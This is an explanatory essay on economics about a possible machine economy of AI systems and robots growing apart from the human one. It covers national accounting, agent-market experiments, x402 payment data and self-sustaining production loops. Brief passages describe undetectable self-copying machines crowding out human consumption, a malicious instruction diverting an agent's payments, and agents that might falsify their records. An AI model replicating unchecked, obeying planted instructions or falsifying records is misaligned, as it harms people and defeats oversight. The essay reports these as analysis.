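# A largely autonomous machine economy growing beside a slower human economy

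## The idea of two economies growing at different speeds

A machine economy is a set of firms, AI systems and robots whose production needs almost no human labour and whose output goes mostly to other machines. The human economy consists of production that depends on human labour and everything people buy for their own use. No machine economy exists yet. Economists and AI researchers treat it as a possibility once AI systems and robots can do nearly all the work people do, and they are most interested in how fast it could grow. Its output might double every year or two while the human economy kept growing at about 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country.

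Suppose AI systems run a copper mine and a quartz quarry. The copper goes to a factory that makes motors, and the quartz goes to plants that refine it into silicon and make chips. A robot factory buys the motors and chips and sells robots back to the mine, the quarry and the plants, which use them to expand production. Almost none of the output goes to households. Suppose also that this machine economy starts at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubles every year at constant prices, while the human economy grows by 2% a year. If human output starts at 100, machine output rises from 1 to 64 in six years, while human output reaches 113. In the seventh year machine output exceeds human output, at 128 to 115. The change would be hard to see in total output at first, because the total grows by only 3% in the first year, but it grows by more than 37% in the seventh.

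In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated that industrial capacity could double every year if robots supplied all the labour and all output went back into building more capacity. He based the calculation on the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. His result depends on AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and he leaves open whether that arrives in 2030 or 2050.

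Others disagree about the date by decades. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. They consider a stricter milestone, in which AI systems have their own mines, chip plants, factories and robots, and could keep expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra believes that poor control software limits today's humanoid robots more than poor hardware does. Lee expects wear, repair costs and the unwritten know-how of people such as chip-plant technicians to delay progress for much longer. Both sets of figures are personal judgements. A machine economy in the looser sense could come sooner,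 since it may still use some human labour.

### Work, purchases and income

Writers on this subject often run three claims together. One is about work: machines do most of it. Another is about purchases: machines buy most of what the economy makes. And one is about income: people receive little of it. ("Machines buy" is shorthand. National accountants recognise only households and legal entities, such as companies and governments, as owners and buyers, so a machine purchase is really a company's purchase of something for its machines.)

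In a hypothetical country, robots make everything, $100 worth a year, and the residents own all the robots through their pension funds. If the residents spend $90 on food, homes and travel and $10 on replacing worn-out robots, robots do all the work but only a tenth of the output goes into robots. If the residents instead spend $20 on themselves and $80 on new robots, most of the output goes into robots, but the residents' income is still $100 because they own the new robots too. The share of output that goes into robots therefore depends on how much the owners save, and the residents' income falls only if somebody or something else comes to own the robots.

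Human purchases do depend on human income. People who receive $10 out of $100 cannot keep buying $50 worth of goods for long unless somebody lends or gives them the difference. A collapse in human income would therefore make machine purchases dominant, but machine purchases can boom without reducing human income.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, place the claim about work and the claim about purchases in successive stages. In the first stage, human labour loses its importance but people remain the main consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on what people consume could therefore fund a government in the first stage but might fail to in the second.

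People's consumption could grow quickly alongside the machine economy. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods and services to people. Measured by what people buy, the human economy would then grow much faster than 2%. The two economies would grow at different speeds only if very little of the machines' output reached people. That is an assumption about trade, ownership and government, and it can't be derived from calculations about robots and steel.

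### From Arthur's second economy to 2026

In *The second economy*, a 2011 essay for McKinsey Quarterly, the economist W. Brian Arthur described an economy of machines. His example was airport check-in. Twenty years earlier, a clerk took a paper ticket and checked the passenger in. By 2011, a traveller put a card into a machine, and in the three or four seconds before the boarding pass came out, computers in several places checked the booking, the seat, the traveller's name against security records and the balance of weight in the aircraft. Similarly, people with clipboards had once processed freight passing through Rotterdam, but by 2011 a scanner exchanged data with shippers and depots along the route. Arthur roughly calculated that this digital economy would match the physical one in size in about two decades, or around 2031.

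But Arthur himself said that his second economy made nothing tangible. It ran bookings, billing, stock control and navigation for an economy of people, who remained the customers. So Arthur was making the claim about work. He also worried about income. He thought machines would produce the wealth whatever anyone did, and that distribution would become the main problem because jobs had been the usual way of sharing wealth out.

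Anton Korinek, an economist now at the University of Virginia, introduced machines as users of output. In two 2018 talks, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* and *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, he treated both people and machines as entities that absorb resources and supply work. According to the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he used "artificially intelligent agent" to mean roughly a computer system that behaves autonomously, senses its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals. He concluded that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". The blogger Scott Alexander had already imagined a similar "ascended economy", in which companies trade with one another and no longer serve anyone.

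Korinek went further and suggested that the split had already begun. The second part of the article from Darden School of Business reports his estimate that the machine side had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human side had almost stagnated. Another Darden piece, *AI and the Future of Work*, gives the period as two decades. Neither includes the calculation. Korinek named Google and Facebook as the most tangible artificially intelligent agents of the time, and pointed to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. These examples show a fast-growing industry, but they are weak evidence for a separate economy because the companies had human shareholders and earned their money from human users.

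The idea returned in 2025 and 2026 in two forms, one concerned with software and the other with physical production. On the software side, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys the economics of AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) deals with markets in which such agents create value among themselves without human labour. The boundary between these markets and the human economy may be porous or sealed. On the physical side, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a progression from AI systems directing human workers to fully autonomous robot factories, once human manual labour has reached its limits. Binder's calculation also concerns the physical form. This form matters more for the question of two speeds, because agents that trade only in software still depend on power stations and chip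 plants that somebody has to build.

A third group of writers asks what the statistics would show. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that trades with the human economy. They estimate that the island contributed about $250 billion to US output in 2025. Arthur had used nearly the same image, a second American economy anchored off San Francisco. Korinek and McKelvey's island is far from being a machine economy, because it buys its chips, electricity and labour from the human economy and sells most of its services back to it.

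### A loaf and an oven

Whether one economy is outgrowing another depends on how statisticians add up output. *Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), a primer from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives the example of a farmer who sells wheat to a miller for $1, a miller who sells flour to a baker for $3, and a baker who sells a loaf to a customer for $7. Sales total $11, but that figure counts the wheat three times and the flour twice. Statisticians avoid this double counting by using value added, which is a producer's sales minus what the producer bought from others and used up. The farmer adds $1, the miller $2 and the baker $4, for a total of $7, the price of the loaf.

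We can add an oven to their example. In the same year, a steelworks sells $8 of steel to an oven maker, who sells the baker an oven for $20.

| Producer | Sales | Inputs used up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Miller | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| Baker | $7 | $3 | $4 |
| Steelworks | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Oven maker | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| Total | $39 | $12 | $27 |

The $27 is this small economy's gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything produced within a territory in a year, excluding goods used up in making other goods. Wheat, flour and steel are intermediate goods because another producer used them up within the year. The loaf is consumption because a person bought it to eat. The baker bought both the flour and the oven for business, but the oven is investment because it will still be in use next year. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) counts equipment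 as investment if producers use it for more than one year. Investment also includes software, which BEA has counted since 1999, and research and development, which it added in 2013.

Investment goods count as final goods even though no person consumes them. An oven that a robot installs in a bakery without staff still adds its $20 to GDP, and a robot that a robot factory sells to a mine adds its price too.

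Value added is also income. BEA divides it into employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and a remainder called gross operating surplus, which is roughly profit before any deduction for wear on equipment. If machines replace the baker's staff, the bakery's $4 of value added can stay the same while wages become profit. The claim about work would then be true of this bakery, with no change in GDP. Whether people have lost income depends on who owns the bakery.

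GDP measures what producers make inside a territory, whoever owns them. US GDP includes all the value a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States adds, even the profit that goes to Japan. Statisticians record who receives the income in separate accounts, so GDP could double in a year when people's wages, dividends and benefits did not rise.

In the second year the baker again sells one loaf for $7, but the oven maker sells two ovens, and the price of an oven has fallen from $20 to $10. Final sales are again $27, so nominal growth, which is growth in money terms, is zero. Real growth is growth in quantities after removing price changes, and here it depends on which year's prices are used as weights. At first-year prices, output rose 74%, from $27 to $47. At second-year prices, it rose 59%, from $17 to $27. US statisticians take the geometric mean of two such figures, which here gives real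 growth of about 66%, although people ate no more bread than in the first year.

Korinek applied the same reasoning to a whole economy in 2018. If the things machines need fall in price faster than the things people need, real growth will be faster when measured with the prices machines face than with the prices people face, even within a single economy.

Output growing at a yearly rate g doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth and one year at 100%. Binder's doubling time of 20 months corresponds to growth of about 52% a year, and a doubling time of two years to about 41%. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works well for ordinary economies but is inaccurate at the faster rates here. For 100% growth, it gives about eight months instead of twelve.

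Several questions remain open. How little would machines have to trade with people before it made sense to speak of a separate economy? Could mines, chip plants and robot factories survive by selling only to one another, and if so, how fast would they grow? Which of their sales would count toward GDP, and whose prices should economists use to measure their real growth? People would have three ways to stay connected to such an economy: selling to it, owning it and taxing it. Would any of these give people a substantial share of its output, and for how long?

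## What would make a machine economy separate

Two economies can be separate in some ways and connected in others. The most obvious connection is trade in goods and services. They may also draw on the same land, energy and minerals, which connects them even if they never trade. For example, if data-centre operators bid up the price of electricity, households pay more whether or not they use AI. People in one economy may own firms in the other. The two may share a currency and banks, so that defaults in one reduce lending in the other. Finally, they may share a legal system, which determines who can own property, sign contracts and collect taxes.

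The openness ratio measures the trade channel:

openness ratio = (sales to people + purchases from people) / value added

If a machine economy adds $1,000 billion of value in a year, sells people $30 billion of goods and buys $20 billion of supplies from them, its openness ratio is 5%. "People" here includes firms that depend on human labour. Economists calculate a similar ratio for countries by dividing exports plus imports by GDP. The ratio can exceed 100% because a producer's sales include the cost of its supplies, while its value added excludes it.

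A sector can be almost fully automated without being separate. Suppose robots replace everyone who works in the bakery from the loaf example. The bakery still sells a $7 loaf to a customer, buys $3 of flour from a miller who employs people, and adds $4 of value. Its openness ratio is (7 + 3) / 4, or 250%. If robots also take over the mill and the farm, the three producers together add $7 of value and sell $7 of bread. The ratio then falls to 100%, and it can't fall further while people eat all the bread.

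A sector can also be separate without being automated. A foreign company might run a mine in a remote district, flying in its miners, shipping in most of their food and shipping out all the ore. If the mine adds $100 million of value a year and buys $2 million of vegetables and guard services from local people, its openness ratio towards the district is 2%, even though hundreds of people work there.

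| Channel | Automated bakery | Remote mine |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | Sells bread to the town, buys local flour | Buys and sells almost nothing locally |
| Land, energy and other inputs | Rents a shop, uses the town's electricity | Occupies local land, runs its own generators |
| Ownership | A local family | Foreign shareholders |
| Money and credit | Local currency, a loan from a local bank | Dollars, loans from abroad |
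| Law | Local courts | National mining law, arbitration abroad |

The openness ratio leaves out dividends, interest, land rent and taxes, because none of these is a purchase of goods or services. People could still own all of a machine economy with a ratio of zero. The value of their holdings would grow while they reinvested everything, and the ratio would rise once they spent dividends on machine-made goods. The ownership channel would close completely only if nobody owned the AI systems. The American AI sector, Korinek and McKelvey's island, is far from closing even the trade channel.

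### Porous and sealed markets

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, calls a market of AI agents permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy and events outside can affect the market. Disturbances can spread between the two even when the openness ratio, which concerns the amount of trade, is low. Agents might sell very little to households and still cause a crisis for them if both depended on the same banks. The 2010 "flash crash" is often cited as a warning. Automated trading probably made it worse, and Hadfield and Koh say the crash wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

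People may build an agent market on purpose, for example to test agents safely, or one may arise unplanned as more people and firms use agents. An unplanned market with no barriers would just be AI agents taking part in the existing economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that agent markets will develop roughly this way unless people intervene, because permeability depends on the choices of many firms, users and governments, and none of them can set it alone.

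The proposed remedy is partial insulation. Agents could trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. On this view, a completely sealed market would be useless. That is a good reason for people not to build one, but it doesn't rule out one arising, because a machine economy that met all its own needs would not have to be useful to anyone outside it. Insulation protects people from crashes in the agent market, but it could also reduce their share of what the agents produce.

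Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which an extreme kind of separation arises without anyone planning it. AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and market participants can't reliably tell them from sound machines. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on the machines being hard to tell apart, because inspectors who could identify the fast copiers would have a reason to remove them.

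### What agents lack in law

Markets depend on people and firms having legal identities. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. A supplier that signs a contract with an agent therefore needs to find a person or company behind the agent before a court can enforce the contract.

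One way to make someone answerable for what an agent does is to require every agent to be registered to a person or organisation. But courts seldom hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little. Another option is to make agents legal persons, as companies are. An agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize to pay damages. The choice would greatly affect how separate a machine economy becomes, because registration would keep a human owner attached to every agent, while legal personhood would let agents accumulate property of their own.

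Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which AI systems cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. But real contracts have gaps, which people fill with shared norms and the prospect of future business. Agents trained for a narrow goal, such as serving as many customers as possible, may have neither. Records of past conduct could help, as long as the agents could not erase or falsify them.

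Liability is just as unsettled. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, if a malicious instruction diverts an agent's spending, the person who delegated the task, the company running the agent, the developer of the model and the merchant might each be responsible. There is also no agreed way to undo a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

These gaps already stop agents from completing ordinary purchases on their own. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), an analyst note for the data company PitchBook, describes an imaginary agent trying to buy a dataset. The agent has to ask a person for missing details before it can choose a vendor, and then it checks a free sample by itself. It can't get the full dataset until a person steps in again, because the vendor requires somebody to open an account, prove their identity and pay in advance. Yang also scored 40 commercial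 agent products from 1 to 5 for autonomy, and the average was 3.2. At level 3, an agent pursues a goal over several steps but needs human approval for important actions.

### Experiments with agent markets

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start trading without being told to. They set up 24 simulated worlds, half using GPT models and half using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with six identical agents in each. Each world was due to last 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called its model, and dropped out at zero. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles, with three available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

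In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers. About 30 of these sustained recipients that could not otherwise have covered the next day's charge, and some others were loans. In an additional world without puzzles, six agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers. In six of the 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who handed out the puzzles, and a few agents traded votes for access to them. Energy and access to work also became more unequal there than in the other six worlds, where the agents held the same elections but a computer assigned the puzzles at random.

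In four further worlds, agents could continue at zero energy. They made only one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed for the puzzles and made 36 promises of access to them. So the transfers depended on scarcity that had consequences, and the word "energy" had little effect on its own.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to trade for the machines' own purposes, since the agents used what they received to keep running. But in the 12 main worlds they earned only 944 units in total, while their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,800, so they ran mostly on their starting energy. Everything they earned came from puzzles that the experimenters supplied and rewarded, so even this small economy depended on an outside buyer.

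In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the agents have human clients from the start. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers and businesses are fictional. An assistant agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. At first it doesn't know which businesses can fill the order or at what price, and the seller doesn't know the customer's budget.

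The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system gave them ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to take the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. A shopkeeper with a better product who takes ten minutes to answer would lose to software that answers at once. People could therefore drop out of selling without anyone deciding to exclude them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

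### What agents bought in 2026

Yang reports that global "agent GDP" was running at $36 billion a year in July 2026. The figure comes from Forsy, a startup that describes itself on Product Hunt as running an exchange for AI agents' work experience and building infrastructure for an "agent economy", so it has a commercial interest in that economy looking large. Forsy starts with the size of each country's economy, estimates how much of the work is digital, how much of that digital work agents could do and how much they already do, and then credits part of the value to the agents. The total includes work where an agent only helps a human worker, so it estimates how useful agents are to people and firms and doesn't measure how much agents trade with one another.

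Payment records are better evidence. Most of the public ones come from x402, a payment method introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in May 2025. When a program requests data or a service from a website, the site replies with a price. The program then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. An intermediary records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the fee. Cards are impractical for very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives one standard US card fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents, about thirty times the price of a one-cent service.

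*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the most studied of the blockchains involved. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. This count is cumulative, so it would rise even if use were declining. Chainalysis' head of research expects exponential growth, but the monthly value of payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to data from the firm Artemis reported in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

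Many of the counted payments aren't trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total. They traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went next. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. Inflating the count costs little because intermediaries cover the fees, and it can be worthwhile because public rankings reward higher counts.

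Ling and colleagues conclude that trade between independent parties was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that can be shown to have reached services in Coinbase's public catalogue from buyers with no visible link to them. The higher figure includes everything they could not prove to be circular. Even the higher figure is about $26 million a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of the $250 billion that Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI contributed to US output in 2025.

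Some of the genuine buyers are ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as AI agents. Hodge (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs. Of $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains over about sixteen months, $25.6 million looked like commerce, and 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like purchases by agents. Hodge assumed that agents pay varying prices, so the estimate misses any agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price. The estimate would have to be too low by a very large factor for agent spending to be substantial.

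These agents mostly act for people. Visa distinguishes agents that book a flight or manage a subscription for somebody from programs that pay other programs tiny amounts for data or computing. There are usually people at both ends of the tiny payments too, although these look more like machine-to-machine trade. Developers put the money in the wallets because they want a task done. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an account of the market by the investor a16z crypto, describes sales teams whose agents pay pennies per request for information about potential customers. The teams want the sales leads, and the company that sells the data keeps the revenue.

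Far more money moves through ordinary company accounts. Yang estimates that firms could spend $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026 on the models, databases and other software that agents use. Software triggers many of these purchases, but companies hold the accounts and pay the bills. Nobody can say how much of this spending agents decide on, because there are no comparable global data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI, as *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out.

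Trade for machine purposes would leave a different pattern in the records. Agents would spend their earnings on things that helped them produce more, and their suppliers would do the same, so money would pass from seller to seller and eventually come back. Ling and colleagues found almost nothing like this between independent parties. Money flowed one way, from many paying wallets to a few large recipients, the largest of which shared hardly any customers. Ordinary shops and their customers would produce a similar one-way pattern, and a seller could also spend its earnings through a bank account that the blockchain doesn't show. The records therefore don't rule out a machine loop elsewhere, but they contain no sign of one.

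## Whether machines can be one another's customers

The payment records contain no machine loop, and many people think one could never work. They argue that firms stop making goods they can't sell, that buyers need income, and that machines won't buy anything because they want nothing. They conclude that if machines took over the work and people lost their wages, nobody would be left to buy what the machines made, and production would collapse.

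### Ghost GDP

The best-known recent version of this argument is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini, 2026), a fictional memo published in February 2026 by the investment research firm Citrini. The memo is dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38%. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more jobs. Commentators in 2028 call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people who earn and spend. For example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan without generating any spending on meals or holidays.

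In one of Citrini's own examples, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million a year. Half of that becomes revenue for AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. In the same scenario, demand for restaurant meals collapses, but chip makers still report record revenue and the big data-centre companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter.

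Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued in a reply that the collapse requires labour income to disappear and, at the same time, the owners of capital to spend none of their profits (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). He thought the second condition had never been met, because owners reinvest profits, pay them out, spend them or pay tax on them.

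### Owners who have had enough

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers what would happen if owners had little use for their profits. On his imagined island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is cheaper. Then somebody invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, so total demand is 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

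Imas turns this into a small model. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Everybody also does some baseline spending that doesn't depend on income. If businesses produce only what people buy, then

output = baseline spending / (1 − average share of extra income spent)

At first, wages make up 60% of income. People spend 90% of wages and 20% of other income, so the average share spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 / 0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts wages to 5% of income, which lowers the average share spent to 0.235. Prices also fall by 30%, but this raises baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

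This first version sets investment at zero, so the money that owners save has no effect. Imas says so, and then adds investment, which is 15% of output before AI. To keep output at 100 after AI, owners would have to invest more than half of it. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, and he calculates that output would fall to about 37, which is roughly what the formula gives if investment stays at 15% of output.

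When people want to save more than businesses want to invest, interest rates usually fall until businesses borrow more. But rates can't go far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. If the rate needed to balance saving and investment is lower than that, output falls instead.

Imas still thinks AI will probably not make the economy shrink, because wages would have to lose nearly all their share of income, and governments would probably intervene before that. He also doubts that rich people ever run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. He does expect weak demand to hold growth back, a much milder claim than the collapse he started with.

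### Investment as demand

The slump in Imas's second version depends on a shortage of things worth investing in. Many forecasts of a machine economy assume instead that building more robots and power stations would be extremely profitable. In that case, owners who didn't want more fish would still have a good reason to buy more nets, as long as the nets could help produce something else.

Output needs buyers, but investment counts as demand, so a mine that orders a robot is a buyer. Buyers need income, and production always creates some, because value added is income for somebody. Machines may want nothing, but they use electricity and wear out, and whoever runs the mine pays for replacements. The conclusion follows from these three premises only with a fourth, that every purchase must eventually lead to something a person consumes.

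Most spending at present is still on human consumption. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divided US spending in mid-2018 between people and machines. He counted consumption as human spending, at $13.9 trillion a year, or 68% of GDP, and investment as machine spending, at $3.6 trillion, or 18%. Government spending, which he treated as shared, was 17%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) He thought the machine figure was far too low, because companies record most of their spending on running computers as a cost, not an investment.

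### A steel company and a robot company

In the 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined a company that takes in steel and sells mining robots, and another that takes in mining robots and sells steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product. They could keep supplying each other and expanding until they had filled the universe with steel and mining robots, even if nobody else wanted either. Alexander didn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

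The mathematics for answering him already existed. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first published in German in 1937, analysed an economy that expands at a steady rate. Its producers make goods mainly from other goods, and production can be circular, with one good helping to make another that helps to make the first. A closed loop is a set of producers that supply all of one another's inputs and need no outside buyer. Its von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output.

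Two goods are enough to show how this works. Suppose production takes a year and uses up the following amounts, counting a robot as used up when it has worn out.

| Product | Steel used up | Robots used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of steel | 0.1 tonnes | 0.2 |
| 1 robot | 1 tonne | 0.2 |

The loop starts with 360 tonnes of steel and 180 robots. Making 600 tonnes of steel takes 60 tonnes and 120 robots, and making 300 robots takes the remaining 300 tonnes and 60 robots. Both stocks therefore grow by 67%. The following year, they grow by 67% again, to 1,000 tonnes and 500 robots.

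Suppose that a robot trades for 2.5 tonnes of steel. At the end of the first year the steel company has 600 tonnes. It keeps 100 tonnes for its own use and exchanges the other 500 for 200 robots. The robot company has 300 robots, so it keeps 100 after the exchange, and it uses the 500 tonnes of steel to build its next 500 robots. The two companies use all the steel and robots between them, and no person has bought anything. Both companies also earn the same return, 67% on the value of what they used up, so neither has a reason to switch to the other's business.

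The loop's growth depends on its proportion of steel to robots, here two tonnes to one robot. At three tonnes to one robot, robots would be scarce, and the loop could grow by only 25% a year in those proportions. At one tonne to one robot, it would use up 1.1 tonnes of steel for every tonne it made. Growth also depends on the recipe. If a robot took 3.6 tonnes of steel instead of one, even the best proportions would give no growth, and with anything above 3.6 the loop would shrink. Whether a loop can sustain itself therefore depends on technology, not on customers.

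People can take some of the output without stopping the growth. If they withdraw a share c of the steel and the robots each year, output is multiplied by 1.67 × (1 − c). Starting from 600 tonnes and 300 robots, the results are:

| Share people take | Left to reinvest | Next year's output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 tonnes, 300 robots | 1,000 tonnes, 500 robots | 67% |
| 10% | 540 tonnes, 270 robots | 900 tonnes, 450 robots | 50% |
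| 40% | 360 tonnes, 180 robots | 600 tonnes, 300 robots | 0% |
| 50% | 300 tonnes, 150 robots | 500 tonnes, 250 robots | −17% |

Any steel that people take out of this loop slows its growth, and if they take more than 40%, the stock of machines shrinks. But taking a smaller share can soon give them more steel each year. If they take 40%, they get 240 tonnes every year. If they take 10%, they get only 60 tonnes in the first year, but the amount grows by half each year and passes 300 tonnes in the fifth.

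An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas summarises a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which people save out of their wages for old age and those savings pay for new machines. Longer-lasting software first raises programmers' wages and later makes most programmers unnecessary. Wages fall, so people save less, and worn-out machines are not replaced. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. The remedy for this slow decline is therefore to invest more of the economy's income, whereas the remedy for a demand collapse is to spend more of it.

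A real loop would need far more than two goods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that extracts its own materials, makes its own parts, assembles robots, builds factories and power plants, and produces the chips used to train the AI that controls the robots. If even one necessary item, such as a lubricant, could come only from human workers, the loop would have to sell people something to pay for it. Estimates from real industrial data, such as Binder's, cover hundreds of goods and give different growth rates from this example, but the principle is the same. Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) restates it for AI firms.

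### People and machines in one model

Von Neumann's loop has no limit on land or ore and no people unless somebody adds them, whereas Korinek's 2018 model includes both people and a scarce resource. Korinek treats people and machines alike, while standard economics treats people as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that receive investment and supply capital services. In the model, a person absorbs food and housing, a robot absorbs steel and electricity, and both supply work. Each population grows if it absorbs more than it needs to maintain itself and shrinks if it absorbs less. Neither needs to want anything for this to happen, since, as Korinek points out, even computer viruses absorb resources without being conscious.

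He also used horses as an example. Horses and people benefited each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and their numbers fell. Farmers had grown a great deal of oats and hay to feed them. They then grew less of both and bought tractors and fuel, and the economy carried on without that demand.

Korinek's frontier shows which combinations of people and machines an economy can support indefinitely. It is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that there are 100 units of land, that one machine does the work of six people, and that each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year for upkeep. In a simple case of Korinek's production function,

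output = √(land × work) = √(100 × (people + 6 × machines))

With no machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce √(100 × 100) = 100 units and use them all. With machines, these are some of the combinations on the frontier:

| People | Machines | Output, all used for upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 120 | 300 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 0 | 600 | 600 |

With machines, the land can therefore support up to 180 people instead of 100. Adding machines beyond 120 leaves less for people, because the extra output no longer covers the extra machines' upkeep. If a machine did only as much work as one person, the land would support any mixture of people and machines that added up to 100, so adding machines would never let it support more people.

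In the bottom row, 600 machines produce 600 units and use them all, so nothing goes unsold. This is the case that the missing-customer objection rules out. Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". But this economy has stopped growing because it has run out of land. The steel-and-robot loop could expand forever because its recipes didn't include land.

Where an economy ends up on the frontier depends on who controls the land. In the top row, if everything earns its competitive price, the 180 people earn only 30 units by working and receive the other 150 as rent. Machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, so they would have nothing left over even if they were legally free. If machines or the firms running them came to own part of the land, the economy would move down the table.

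Both models prove that a closed loop is possible, in the sense that its inputs and outputs can balance year after year without a human buyer. They don't test whether goods might go unsold, because both assume that all goods are sold. Korinek's equations require human and machine use to add up to output. In the steel-and-robot example, each company spends everything it earns on more inputs as soon as it can. A company that expected weak sales might hold on to its money instead, as in Imas's slump, but neither model includes such expectations.

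### Who would start the loop

Alexander raised a different objection to his own idea. People existed before companies, so the first companies must have sold to people. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on. However long the chain becomes, it exists to serve somebody at the end. People would also be the "stockholders of last resort", because people had to fund the first company, which then invested in others. A loop of companies serving nobody could arise only by accident or because a rich person paid for one, and Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

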